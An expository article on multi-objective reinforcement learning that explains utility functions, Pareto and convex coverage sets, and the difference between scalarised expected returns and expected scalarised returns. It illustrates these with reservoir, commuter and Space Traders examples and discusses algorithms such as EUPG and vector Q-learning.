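# The utility-based approach to multi-objective reinforcement learning: scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns

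## Multi-objective reinforcement learning and the user's utility function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that expresses how good the immediate result was. The agent looks for a policy, a rule that determines which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent instead receives a separate reward for each thing the user cares about, and someone has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another.

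Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, illustrate the subject with a reservoir behind a dam, whose operator decides how much water to release. Farmers downstream need water in the irrigation season, so the operator has to store it through winter and spring, but a fuller reservoir is more likely to flood its shores. The conflict persists because, on average, too little water flows in to meet the demand.

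The formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP). It consists of a set of states (here the water level), a set of actions (the amount released), the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and a reward function. It differs from an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) only in its reward function, which yields a vector of d ≥ 2 numbers, one per objective. A single run of a policy π produces the return vector G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which is random because events such as rainfall are random. The expectation of G, V^π = E[G], is the policy's value vector.

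With one objective, values put all policies in order from a given starting point. Value vectors do not. Take four reservoir policies with invented scores, where each score is a cost with a minus sign, so that 0 is best:

| Policy | Flooding | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| Low lake | 0 | −10 |
| High lake | −10 | 0 |
| Middle lake | −6 | −6 |
| Erratic | −7 | −8 |

Middle lake beats Erratic on both objectives. We can't rank Low lake, High lake and Middle lake from their scores alone, because each beats each of the others on one objective. The ordering is only partial, and completing it requires knowing what the user wants.

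### Utility functions and solution sets

A utility function u, also called a scalarisation function, supplies that knowledge by mapping a vector of results to one number that expresses how good those results are for the user. The simplest kind is linear, u(V) = w·V, with positive weights w that sum to 1. It suits a mine that sells several minerals at market prices, where the weights are the prices per kilo, rescaled to sum to 1. A weighted sum of expected totals equals the expected total of the weighted rewards, so one can apply the weights to each reward as it arrives and solve an ordinary MDP.

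A much weaker assumption is that u is monotonically increasing, meaning that utility rises whenever a policy gains on one objective and loses on none. Linear functions with positive weights satisfy this, and so do many non-linear ones. A user who puts weight w on flooding and 1 − w on irrigation values Low lake at −10(1 − w), High lake at −10w and Middle lake at −6. The better of Low lake and High lake is always worth at least −5, so no user with a linear utility function will choose Middle lake. Suppose instead that utility is minus the sum of the squared losses on the two objectives. Low lake and High lake then score −100 each and Middle lake scores −72, so the user chooses Middle lake.

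Several sets of policies follow from these assumptions. One policy Pareto-dominates another if its value vector is at least as high in every objective and higher in at least one. The Pareto front contains every policy that no other policy dominates, which here means all but Erratic. The convex hull contains every policy that is optimal for some choice of linear weights, which here means Low lake and High lake. Either set can contain redundant policies, such as two with the same value vector. A coverage set can omit these because it only needs to contain an optimal policy for each utility function the user might have. It is called a convex coverage set when it covers all linear functions, and a Pareto coverage set when it covers all monotonically increasing ones.

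Stochastic policies can simplify the problem. For example, an operator who tosses a coin before each run to choose between Low lake and High lake gets a value vector of (−5, −5), which dominates that of Middle lake. In general, where stochastic policies are acceptable, a convex coverage set is enough to build an optimal policy for any monotonically increasing u. This analysis applies u to the value vector, but one can instead apply a non-linear u to the return vector of each run.

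### Deriving the solution instead of assuming it

Early work in the field mostly treated the Pareto front as the solution and tried to compute it. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, called this the axiomatic approach and proposed a utility-based approach instead. They argued that someone always has to choose one policy to run, and that this choice reduces the value vector to a single utility, even if only in the user's mind. What counts as a solution then depends on what is known about the utility function u, which policies the user will accept, and whether one policy is enough. In the table below, a stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a non-stationary policy may also depend on other information, such as the rewards collected so far.

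| | One policy, deterministic | One policy, stochastic allowed | Several policies, deterministic | Several policies, stochastic allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear u | One deterministic stationary policy | The same | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies | The same |
| Monotonically increasing u | One deterministic non-stationary policy | A mixture of deterministic stationary policies | Pareto coverage set of deterministic non-stationary policies | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies |

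Pareto coverage appears in only one combination. In the others, an axiomatic method computes more than the user needs, and finding the Pareto front can take a great deal of computation. However, the method requires knowing only that u is monotonic, and Hayes and colleagues accept it where nothing more can be learned about u.

Their guide, by eighteen authors including three of the survey's four, made the approach into a working method. They wrote it for researchers who already know single-objective reinforcement learning and for practitioners who meet multi-objective problems in their work. It has five steps:

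1. Collect what is known in advance about the user's utility: whether it is linear, for instance, and whether the user cares about the average over many runs or the result of each.
2. Decide which policies are allowed. Nobody living below the dam would accept a policy with some chance of emptying the lake, so the reservoir calls for a deterministic one.
3. Derive the solution concept from these two answers, as in the table.
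4. Select or design an algorithm that fits it. If u is known and stable, an algorithm that learns one policy will do; otherwise it should learn several.
5. If there are several policies, design a way for the user to choose. With a handful, one can simply show the value vectors. With many, a program can put pairs of outcomes to the user and fit a statistical model of u to the answers.

At the fifth step, Hayes and colleagues warn that learned value vectors are estimates, often noisy or biased, so a user who relies on them may pick the wrong policy and then be disappointed by it. They recommend testing each candidate policy separately before the user chooses one.

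When u becomes known also matters, and the guide distinguishes six scenarios, the first three adapted from the survey. In the unknown utility function scenario, u becomes known only after learning. For example, a transport authority that must buy pollution credits at a fluctuating price can compute a coverage set once and pick a policy when it sees the day's price. In the decision support scenario, nobody specifies u explicitly. A council weighing a faster train line against a spoiled view may be unable to put a price on the view but still able to choose between concrete plans. In the known utility function scenario, u is available from the start and one policy is enough. If the user cares about the result of each run, the task can also be reduced to a scalar problem, though this adds complexity.

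The guide adds three scenarios for users whose preferences are not yet settled. In the interactive scenario, the agent asks the user about preferences while it learns. The dynamic scenario covers preferences that change over time, as when a new government inherits its predecessor's plans for buying military equipment. In the review and adjust scenario, the user inspects the chosen policy and may then choose a different one or redefine the problem. For example, a city that treats pollution as one objective may find that its traffic policy concentrates fumes around a school, and decide to make air quality there a separate objective.

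### How good is a set of policies?

An algorithm that returns a set of policies needs a different test from one that returns a single policy. The usual measure is hypervolume, the volume of the space of value vectors that the set dominates, counted from a reference point that the researcher chooses. In the reservoir example, with a reference point of (−12, −12), Low lake and High lake together dominate an area of 44. Adding Middle lake raises it to 60, but a user with linear preferences gains nothing from the addition. Hayes and colleagues object to hypervolume for this reason, and also because an extreme policy that nobody wants can add a lot of volume, while a valuable one close to its neighbours adds little.

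They prefer two measures stated in terms of utility. The expected utility metric is the average, over a probability distribution of possible users, of the utility each gets from the best policy in the set. If the users' linear weights are uniformly distributed, a set containing only Low lake scores −5, and a set containing Low lake and High lake scores −2.5. Maximal utility loss is the most utility any user could lose by choosing from this set instead of from the full set of optimal policies. With Low lake alone, the loss approaches 10 for a user who cares almost only about irrigation.

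Expected utility requires a believable distribution over users, and maximal loss requires the true optimal set or a good substitute, such as the pooled results of all the algorithms under comparison. Hayes and colleagues support their preference for utility-based measures with a reservoir experiment in which, at one point in training, expected utility almost doubled while hypervolume rose by only 30%. These percentages are not very informative, because the scores were negative and both the zero of a utility scale and the reference point for hypervolume are arbitrary. The experiment does show that the two measures need not change in proportion.

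### Is one number enough?

Most designers combine all the objectives into a single reward (for example, a large penalty for a flood and a small one for each day of unmet demand) instead of computing a solution set. They train the agent, look at what it does, change the numbers and train it again. Hayes and colleagues criticise this process on five grounds.

Adjusting a single reward until the agent behaves acceptably can miss much better behaviour, because the search stops at the first acceptable result. It also leaves the decision to engineers rather than stakeholders, and the engineers must guess both what the stakeholders want and what a change in the reward will do. Doubling the reward for power, for example, does not double the power produced. A reservoir experiment supports this point. A single-objective method was trained 30 times with randomly drawn linear weights, and the great majority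 of the results clustered around the same compromise. A likely reason is that flooding scores varied far more widely than irrigation scores, so most weightings effectively put floods first.

A third complaint is that a scalar reward makes an agent's decisions hard to explain. A household robot that broke a vase could report only that swerving would have had a value 3.451 lower. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, and its owner could then dispute either the estimate or the priority. Fourth, some preferences do not fit an additive reward. If harm is the square of total flood damage, two seasons with a damage of 5 each cause a harm of 100, but squaring each season's damage and adding the results gives only 50. Lastly, people change their minds, and an agent trained on one fixed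 combination of objectives then needs retraining.

The guide offers as evidence two studies of a wet clutch, a transmission part that should engage quickly, smoothly and with little torque loss. Van Vaerenbergh, Rodriguez and colleagues (2012) first learned a control signal in simulation, then improved it on the real clutch with a different reward function. Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues (2013), in *On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods*, compared several ways of combining the objectives and searched through their settings. Hayes and colleagues report that some of the resulting policies were better than those of the earlier study. This supports the complaint about half-blind search, though only on one device. It is weaker support for vector rewards themselves, because Brys and colleagues still scalarised, although they did so systematically.

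The opposing view is Sutton's reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward. A reservoir can still have several objectives under this hypothesis, but Roijers and colleagues take it to imply that the MOMDP can always be converted into an ordinary MDP. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in 2021 and argued that maximising such a reward is enough to produce intelligence. They regarded multi-objective learning as a specialised case whose solutions would not generalise. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the vector case is the general one, because a scalar is a vector of length one. They conceded that an agent with a single reward might develop ways of balancing several goals, much as evolution, which selects for reproduction alone, produced animals with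 separate drives for food, water and company. But they thought it more practical to design the agent to balance its goals from the start.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what the hypothesis requires. They describe goals as preferences between probability distributions over histories, a history being the whole sequence of observations and actions. Four of their conditions are the classical axioms of expected utility theory:

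- completeness: the user can compare any two options, if only to declare them equally good;
- transitivity: preferences do not run in circles;
- independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their order;
- continuity: for any option ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.

These four axioms already guarantee a utility function over histories, and the reward for a step can be the change in utility it brings. But that reward may depend on all earlier steps. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom, which states that placing the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a fixed discount for that step. The five axioms together are necessary and sufficient for such a reward to exist.

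Ordinary multi-objective preferences can violate these axioms. Suppose the operator wants the best irrigation compatible with an average flood cost of at most 5. High lake exceeds the limit, so the operator prefers Low lake. If each is then mixed half and half with Low lake, Low lake stays at (0, −10), while High lake becomes (−5, −5), which meets the limit and irrigates better. The operator now prefers the mixture containing High lake, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that constrained problems can fall outside the hypothesis. The theorem is consistent with concluding either that the hypothesis is too narrow or that the operator's preference is not rational.

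Completeness is a problem for both camps. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar reward can only encode goals that are comparable and commensurable. A utility function has the same limitation, since it turns every vector into one number. Vamplew and colleagues cite lexicographic preferences as something a scalar cannot represent, for example when no gain in irrigation, however large, makes up for the slightest increase in flooding. Over a continuous range of outcomes, no real-valued u can represent them either. The utility-based approach therefore does not help someone who believes that some values cannot be weighed against each other. Its advantage lies in who chooses the scalar reward, when, and with what information. Four of the five complaints concern these questions and would stand even if the hypothesis were true. Only the complaint about additive rewards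 depends on whether a suitable scalar reward exists.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to single-objective learning in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Any MDP is an MOMDP with a one-element reward vector, and standard reinforcement learning is the case where u leaves that element unchanged. Choosing another u separates the description of the environment from what the user wants, and lets an algorithm learn policies for many versions of u at once. Their example is a mining company considering a risky excavation that might leave it unable to fulfil its contracts. The reward is the quantity mined. The utility is the market value of the total, minus a penalty p and an estimated reputational cost h if the company breaches a contract. Because nobody knows h, the agent learns a policy for each of a range of values, and the managers choose among them.

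They propose the same treatment for attitudes to risk and for the discount factor, which designers normally fix before training without seeing its effect. They also suggest a utility of −|ω − G|, where G is now a single number, for an agent that should collect about ω units of a resource and then stop. This utility drops the assumption that more is always better, which the Pareto front depends on. They acknowledge that when u is non-linear, standard algorithms that build up the value of a policy step by step may no longer work. The paper, published in a conference track for speculative ideas, sets out a research programme and contains no experiments.

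## Scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns

A policy's return vector G varies from run to run, so scoring the policy with a utility function u requires averaging. The scalarised expected returns (SER) criterion averages the return vectors and then applies u, giving the score u(E[G]). The expected scalarised returns (ESR) criterion applies u to each run's return vector and then averages the utilities, giving E[u(G)]. Roijers and colleagues described both in their survey but knew of no work on multi-objective Markov decision processes that used ESR. According to Hayes and colleagues, SER was still the more common criterion in multi-objective reinforcement learning in 2022, although most work on multi-objective games used ESR.

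### When the order matters

If u is linear, the order makes no difference, because w·E[G] = E[w·G] for every policy.

If u is non-linear, Jensen's inequality often determines which score is higher. A concave u bends downwards, as when each further unit of a good is worth less than the one before. In that case E[u(G)] ≤ u(E[G]), so a policy never scores higher under ESR than under SER. If u is convex, it bends upwards and the inequality is reversed. If a concave or convex u has no straight stretches, the two scores are equal only when every run yields the same return vector. Jensen's inequality does not apply if u is neither concave nor convex, for example if it drops suddenly at a limit.

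The gap between SER and ESR differs between policies, so the choice of criterion can change which policy is best. In the reservoir example, suppose the utility u is the concave function equal to minus the sum of the squared losses, and that Low lake, High lake and Middle lake each yield exactly their value vector in every run. Tossing a coin to choose between Low lake and High lake gives a value vector of (−5, −5) and an SER of −50, which is better than Middle lake's −72. But every run of the coin-toss policy has a utility of −100, so its ESR is −100 and Middle lake is better under ESR. With this u, the gap always equals the sum of the variances of the objectives, here 25 + 25.

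A value vector is therefore not enough to compute ESR. A policy that always returned (−5, −5) would have the same value vector as the coin toss, but an ESR of −50. When stochastic policies are acceptable, a convex coverage set is enough under SER, but for the same reason this result does not hold under ESR.

Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024), in *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation*, study whether to average or scalarise first outside reinforcement learning. They see a practical advantage in averaging first, because it gives the user an ordinary multi-objective problem that is easy to explain to other stakeholders. Scalarising first requires a utility function, or a set of candidate utility functions, from the outset.

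The two criteria can disagree even when the policy is deterministic. In an example by Roijers and colleagues, the agent makes a single choice between two actions. The risky action leads, with equal probability, to a state that gives a reward of (3, 0) at every later step or to one that gives (0, 3). The safe action always leads to a state that gives (1, 1) at every later step. Utility is the product of the two returns. Ignoring a discounting factor common to all the returns, the risky action has a value vector of (1.5, 1.5), so its SER is 2.25. Its ESR is 0, because every run has a return of 0 on one objective. The safe action has a utility of 1 under both criteria, so the risky action is best under SER and the safe action is best under ESR.

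### A worked example

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small problem in which linear utility, SER and ESR lead to three different answers. The agent chooses once among three actions with deterministic return vectors (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The utility function, u(x, y) = ln x + ln y = ln(xy), increases with the product of the returns, which favours balanced results.

A user with a linear utility function never chooses (4, 4), because it scores 4 whatever the weights, while the better of the other two actions scores at least 5.

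Under SER, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of choosing (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The task is to maximise

log(9p₁ + 4p₂ + p₃) + log(p₁ + 4p₂ + 9p₃).

The two expected returns add up to 10(p₁ + p₃) + 8p₂, which reaches its maximum of 10 only if p₂ = 0. For a fixed sum, the product of two numbers is largest when they are equal. The best policy is therefore an even mix of (9, 1) and (1, 9), with a value vector of (5, 5) and a score of log 25.

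Under ESR, the score is p₁ log 9 + p₂ log 16 + p₃ log 9. This is a weighted average of the three actions' utilities, so always choosing (4, 4) is optimal.

| Policy | Value vector | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (9, 1) | (9, 1) | log 9 ≈ 2.20 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| Always (1, 9) | (1, 9) | log 9 ≈ 2.20 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| Always (4, 4) | (4, 4) | log 16 ≈ 2.77 | log 16 ≈ 2.77 |
| Even mix of (9, 1) and (1, 9) | (5, 5) | log 25 ≈ 3.22 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |

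The even mix has the highest SER in the table and shares the lowest ESR. With the convex utility x² + y², the mix instead scores higher under ESR (82) than under SER (50). A third utility function, based on an example by Tu and colleagues, is the distance from a target, where smaller is better. If the target is (5, 5), the mix's average return equals the target, but the return from each run is about 5.7 away from it. The action (4, 4) always gives a return about 1.4 away.

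The same pattern appears in a larger simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which a taxi has 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers whose routes lie far apart. In 100 runs of each policy, the one trained for ESR consistently served both groups within a run. The one trained for SER served only one group per run and varied which one, so the groups were balanced only on average.

### Does the number of runs decide?

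A common rule of thumb is to use SER if the policy will run many times and ESR if it will run once. The guide by Hayes and colleagues recommends ESR if the user will execute the policy "once or a number of times" and SER if the user will execute it "multiple times", so a policy that will run five times fits both descriptions.

Roijers and colleagues originally stated two conditions for SER: the policy runs many times, and the return accumulates across runs, for example because the same person uses it each time. They recommended ESR if either condition does not hold. The second condition matters in medicine, where a hospital may apply one treatment policy to thousands of patients but treat each patient for the illness only once. A policy might give one patient strong relief with severe side effects, and the next patient little relief with mild side effects. Its averages may look excellent,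 but probably neither patient would be satisfied. ESR is therefore the right criterion here, even though the policy runs many times.

SER can be inappropriate even when the same user repeats the task, as the guide's example of a commuter shows. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals make up for late ones, and SER is appropriate. If the employer imposes a fine for each late arrival, the commuter needs ESR. Suppose the commuter leaves 35 minutes before work starts. One route takes 20 or 40 minutes with equal probability, and another always takes 32. The variable route takes 30 minutes on average, so applying the fine to the average makes it look both faster and free of fines, although the commuter would be fined on about half of working days.

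Expected utility depends on whether utility comes from each run or from the average of the runs, and the number of runs matters only in the second case. In the worked example, if the user's utility comes from each run, the even mix is worth log 9 per run however often the agent repeats it. If it comes from the average of N independent runs, the expected utility is the expectation of u applied to that average. For N = 2, the two runs differ half the time and average (5, 5). Otherwise they are the same and average (9, 1) or (1, 9). The expected utility is therefore ½ log 25 + ½ log 9 = log 15. For N = 3, all three runs agree with probability ¼. Otherwise they split two to one, and the product of the two average returns is about 23.2. The expected utility is then ¼ log 9 + ¾ log 23.2, or about log 18.3.

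| Runs averaged (N) | Expected utility of the even mix |
|---|---|
| 1 | log 9 |
| 2 | log 15 |
| 3 | about log 18.3 |
| 10 | about log 23.3 |
| N → ∞ | log 25 |

The action (4, 4) has utility log 16 for every N, so the mix first exceeds it at the third run. The first row of the table is the ESR of the mix and the last is its SER. So as few as three runs can count as "many", though the number depends on u and on how much the returns vary.

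Two papers study this dependence on N in general, for objectives that are functions of how often a policy visits each state. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) examines the loss from optimising for infinitely many runs when only N will take place. It proves that this loss is at most proportional to 1/√N if the objective has a bounded slope. The loss can be serious when N is small, and the paper's examples are a trading strategy that an investor can deploy only once and a robot that trains in simulation but has to perform in a single real episode.

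They also suggested that the difference would fade if each run went on forever. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, show that it can persist. In their counterexample, the agent's first action takes it into one of two states that it can never leave. A single run, however long, contains only one of the two possibilities, as in the survey's example with (3, 0) and (0, 3). They prove that, for strongly curved objectives, the gap is at least proportional to the variance of a single run divided by N.

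The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the agent tosses its coin only once and then repeats the same action for ever, the average is (9, 1) or (1, 9) for every N, and the utility of the mix never rises above log 9. A drought that lasts for years would have a similar effect on a reservoir, because bad seasons would cluster instead of being offset by good ones. An agent that remembers its previous run can instead alternate between (9, 1) and (1, 9), which guarantees an average of (5, 5) after two runs.

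A single run does not always call for ESR either. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) discusses a 1967 example by the economist Peter Diamond. One option gives the whole benefit to a particular person, and the other uses a lottery to decide which of two people gets it. A planner who adds up the two people's expected utilities is indifferent, but Diamond argued that fairness favours the lottery. If each person's benefit is an objective, the first option has the value vector (1, 0) and the lottery has (½, ½), which is better under SER with a utility function such as the product. This holds even if the draw happens only once, because the planner values people's chances as well as what they end up with.

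Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite view of fairness. They measure welfare by the square root of the product of two users' returns and compare two policies. The first yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, so its average return has a welfare of 0.5 although every run has a welfare of 0. The second achieves a welfare slightly below 0.5 in every run. They choose ESR, which favours the second policy, because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run. The disagreement is about whether fairness concerns users' chances or their actual results, and the number of runs does not settle that.

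### The independence objection

SER with a non-linear u conflicts with expected utility theory. Preferences between lotteries satisfy the theory's four axioms exactly when they amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function over outcomes. ESR has this form by definition, with the return vector as the outcome. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that any objective that cannot be written as the expected utility of a trajectory must violate at least one of the axioms. SER with a non-linear u violates independence. It still satisfies completeness and transitivity, because it assigns a number to every policy, and it satisfies continuity if u is continuous.

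The worked example contains a violation. Under SER, (4, 4) is better than (9, 1), since log 16 is more than log 9. Mixing each of them half and half with (1, 9) reverses the order. The mixture with (4, 4) has a value vector of (2.5, 6.5) and a score of log 16.25, while the mixture with (9, 1) has a value vector of (5, 5) and a score of log 25.

SER can rank a lottery above all its prizes. The even mix scores log 25, but each outcome of the coin toss is worth only log 9. This is impossible in expected utility theory, where the value of a lottery is an average of the values of its prizes. As a result, a user who tosses the coin, gets (9, 1) and then applies SER afresh would prefer to toss again, and would still prefer this after every further toss.

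Defenders of SER can reply that if the user's utility comes from the average of many runs, the prize is that average, not (9, 1) or (1, 9). The mix then gives an average close to (5, 5) almost every time. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) describe a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about its average power consumption, throughput and latency. The result for a single video is not a prize. If the company ranks policies by the expected utility of the average over N videos, its ranking satisfies all four axioms, and SER is the limit of that ranking as N grows.

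This reply works only if the returns are actually averaged. Someone who applies SER to a single run needs a different defence, such as Diamond's view that fair chances have value. They can also refuse the second toss because a fair toss has already happened. But then they value (9, 1) more after a fair toss than without one, and a utility function of return vectors alone cannot represent that difference.

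The objection also applies to the reservoir operator's limit on flood costs, which violated independence because the limit was on the average cost across runs. If the operator instead counted a fixed penalty for each run that exceeded the limit, the preference would be an expected utility and would satisfy independence.

### Applying utility at every step

Both criteria add up the rewards of a run before applying u. Mertens and colleagues compare them with a third criterion, returns of scalarised rewards (RSR), which applies u to the reward vector at each step and then adds up the results. The score is E[Σ γᵗu(Rₜ)], where Rₜ is the reward vector at step t. This is ordinary single-objective reinforcement learning with u(Rₜ) as the reward. All three criteria lead to the same optimal policies when u is linear.

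When u is non-linear, RSR can differ from SER and ESR even if nothing is random. Suppose utility is the product of the two objectives and there is no discounting. A run that gives rewards of (4, 0) and then (0, 4) has a return vector of (4, 4), which has a utility of 16 under both. A run that gives (1, 1) twice has a return vector of (2, 2), which has a utility of 4. Under RSR, the first run scores 0 + 0 = 0 and the second scores 1 + 1 = 2, so RSR reverses the order.

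RSR is appropriate when harm or benefit arises at each step separately. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits obstacles. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, but many light bumps do not add up to one violent crash. Similarly, flood damage should be squared for each season if the shore recovers between seasons, but squared as a total if the damage builds up. Some problems involve several timescales. A toxic substance, for example, can injure through a single large dose or through many small ones. Mertens and colleagues therefore call for methods that combine the criteria.

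Which criterion fits also depends on what the designer treats as a step and a run. If the commuter's whole year is one run and each day is a step, RSR fits the strict employer's daily fine, and ESR fits the flexible employer's concern with punctuality over the year.

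## Finding optimal policies under each criterion

### Why ESR requires memory

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, V(s) = max E[r + γV(s′)], where the maximum is over actions. The value of a state s is the expected immediate reward of the best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state s′. An agent can therefore choose the best action in each state without knowing how it got there, because the rewards it has already collected add the same amount to every option.

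Under ESR with a non-linear u, the best action in a state can depend on the reward already accrued. The agent has to maximise the expectation of u(accrued reward + future rewards), and a non-linear u does not split into one term for the past and one for the future. Kim and colleagues illustrate this by adding an earlier reward to their choice between (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). With nothing accrued, (4, 4) has the highest product. If the agent reaches the same state with an accrued reward of (2, 0), the totals are (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27, so (1, 9) is now best. Similarly, in their taxi example, the policy trained for ESR switched groups halfway through a run, after three deliveries for one group, while the policy trained for SER carried on with the first.

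The remedy is to let the policy depend on the augmented state, which includes the accrued reward A and, where needed, the time step. The agent then receives a scalar reward for each step, equal to the utility that the step adds:

u(A + r) − u(A).

These rewards sum to u(G) − u(0), the utility of the whole run minus a constant, because the intermediate terms cancel. The constant does not affect which policy is best. Suppose utility is the product of two objectives and a run yields rewards of (2, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 2). The accrued reward goes from (0, 0) to (2, 1), (3, 4) and (3, 6), and its utility goes from 0 to 2, 12 and 18. The scalar rewards are therefore 2, 10 and 6, which add up to u(G) = 18. If u(0) is undefined, as with logarithms, the first step can earn u(r) instead. With discounting, each reward is discounted when it is added to A, and the scalar rewards are not discounted again.

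This leaves an ordinary single-objective problem. The Bellman equation holds again, any standard algorithm applies, and a deterministic policy on the augmented state is enough. Earlier methods gave the whole of u(G) as reward at the last step. Kim and colleagues prefer to give it incrementally because the agent then gets feedback throughout the run.

Augmenting the state with the accrued reward makes the state space much larger. If each of 50 steps yields 0 or 1 on each of two objectives, the accrued reward can take 51² = 2,601 values, and with three objectives it can take 132,651. If rewards are real numbers, there may be infinitely many augmented states even when the environment has only a few states.

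### Expected Utility Policy Gradient

Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé proposed Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG) in 2018. It adjusts the policy directly instead of first estimating the value of each state:

1. A neural network with parameters θ takes the augmented state as input and outputs a probability for each action.
2. The agent completes one run, choosing its actions with these probabilities.
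3. It adds up the rewards to get the return vector G and computes u(G).
4. For each step t, it changes θ in proportion to u(G)∇log π(aₜ | sₜ, Aₜ, t), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The higher the utility of the run, the more this favours the actions taken in it.
5. It repeats the process with new runs.

On average, these changes follow the gradient of the ESR score. Ordinary policy gradient methods often weight an action only by the rewards that come after it, since it cannot affect earlier ones. EUPG has to include the earlier rewards because u applies to the whole return. Subtracting u(Aₜ) from the weight would leave the average update unchanged and make the weight equal to the sum of the incremental rewards from step t onwards, so the two approaches optimise the same objective.

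EUPG only needs to be able to compute u for each run, so u does not have to be differentiable. But u has to be known before training, and the updates are noisy because one number for the whole run determines the weight of every action in it.

### Why SER requires a view of the whole policy

Because SER scores the average of all runs, the worth of an action depends partly on runs that never reach the state in which the agent takes it. Space Traders, a small test problem by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, shows why this matters. A ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can travel in three ways:

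| Leg | Action | Chance of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Indirect | 100% | 12 | – |
| A to B | Direct | 90% | 6 | 1 |
| A to B | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | Indirect | 100% | 10 | – |
| B to A | Direct | 90% | 8 | 7 |
| B to A | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The user wants the fastest policy that completes at least 88% of round trips. The best deterministic policy goes out directly and returns indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units on average.

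A ship at B can save time by returning directly, with a 90% chance of success. Whether this is acceptable depends on how ships travelled out. If they all went indirectly, overall success is also 90%, which is acceptable. If they went directly, a tenth of them never reached B, and overall success would be only 81%. The ship's accrued reward does not reveal this difference, because the success reward is given only at the end of the round trip and is still 0 at B.

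A random policy can do better still. Suppose the ship teleports to B with probability 0.8, travels there indirectly otherwise, and always returns indirectly. It succeeds exactly 88% of the time and takes 11.2 units on average. SER can therefore require randomness, but it does not require memory where random policies are acceptable. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) uses the standard result that, for every policy, some stationary policy has the same value vector from a given starting state. ESR can require memory but does not require randomness.

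### How Q-learning fails under SER

Q-learning estimates, for each state and action, the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. The multi-objective version stores these estimates as vectors. For ESR, it adds the reward accrued so far to each action's vector, applies u to the sum and chooses the action with the highest result. For SER, it adds the expected rewards of the steps so far instead of the actual ones.

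Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, tested this algorithm and three modifications on Space Traders. They trained each in 20 trials of 20,000 runs and counted how often it ended with the best deterministic policy. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each new run changes the estimates, was constant in one set of trials and fell to zero in another.

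| Method | Successes out of 20, constant rate | Successes out of 20, falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard vector Q-learning | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty for failed trips | 10 | 20 |
| Statistics from all runs | 15 | 20 |
| Choice between whole policies | 14 | 20 |

With a falling rate, the standard algorithm always learned to travel out indirectly and return directly, which takes 19.9 units of time. At B, a direct return met the 88% threshold and was faster, so the algorithm chose it regardless of what had happened before. Given that return, only an indirect outward trip kept overall success high enough.

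The first modification gives a reward of −1 on the success objective when a ship is lost. After a direct outward trip, the expected accrued reward at B is then −0.1, which lets the agent take the lost ships into account. But when Ding and colleagues added a state that delayed the penalty by one step, the method failed in every trial.

Another modification records how often runs visit each state and the average return of runs that don't visit it, and uses both to estimate the overall effect of an action. This method failed in every trial when the researchers swapped the travel times of the two legs, a change that makes an indirect trip out and a direct trip back optimal. Its statistics included exploratory actions, which the agent takes only to learn. Some of these lost the ship before it reached B, so the agent underestimated how often its actual policy would get there.

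Choosing one of the nine deterministic policies before each run avoids this difficulty, since the agent makes no separate decision at B. In the published version of the study, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) report that this method, with a falling learning rate, succeeded in all but one trial across all variants of the problem. However, the method does not scale, because even three actions and ten states give 59,049 deterministic policies.

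The difference between the two columns comes from noisy estimates. In ordinary Q-learning, a small error can only make the agent prefer an action that is almost as good, but with a threshold it can make an unacceptable policy look like the best one. In one trial, a lucky streak pushed the estimated success rate of travelling directly both ways above 88%, when the true rate is 81%.

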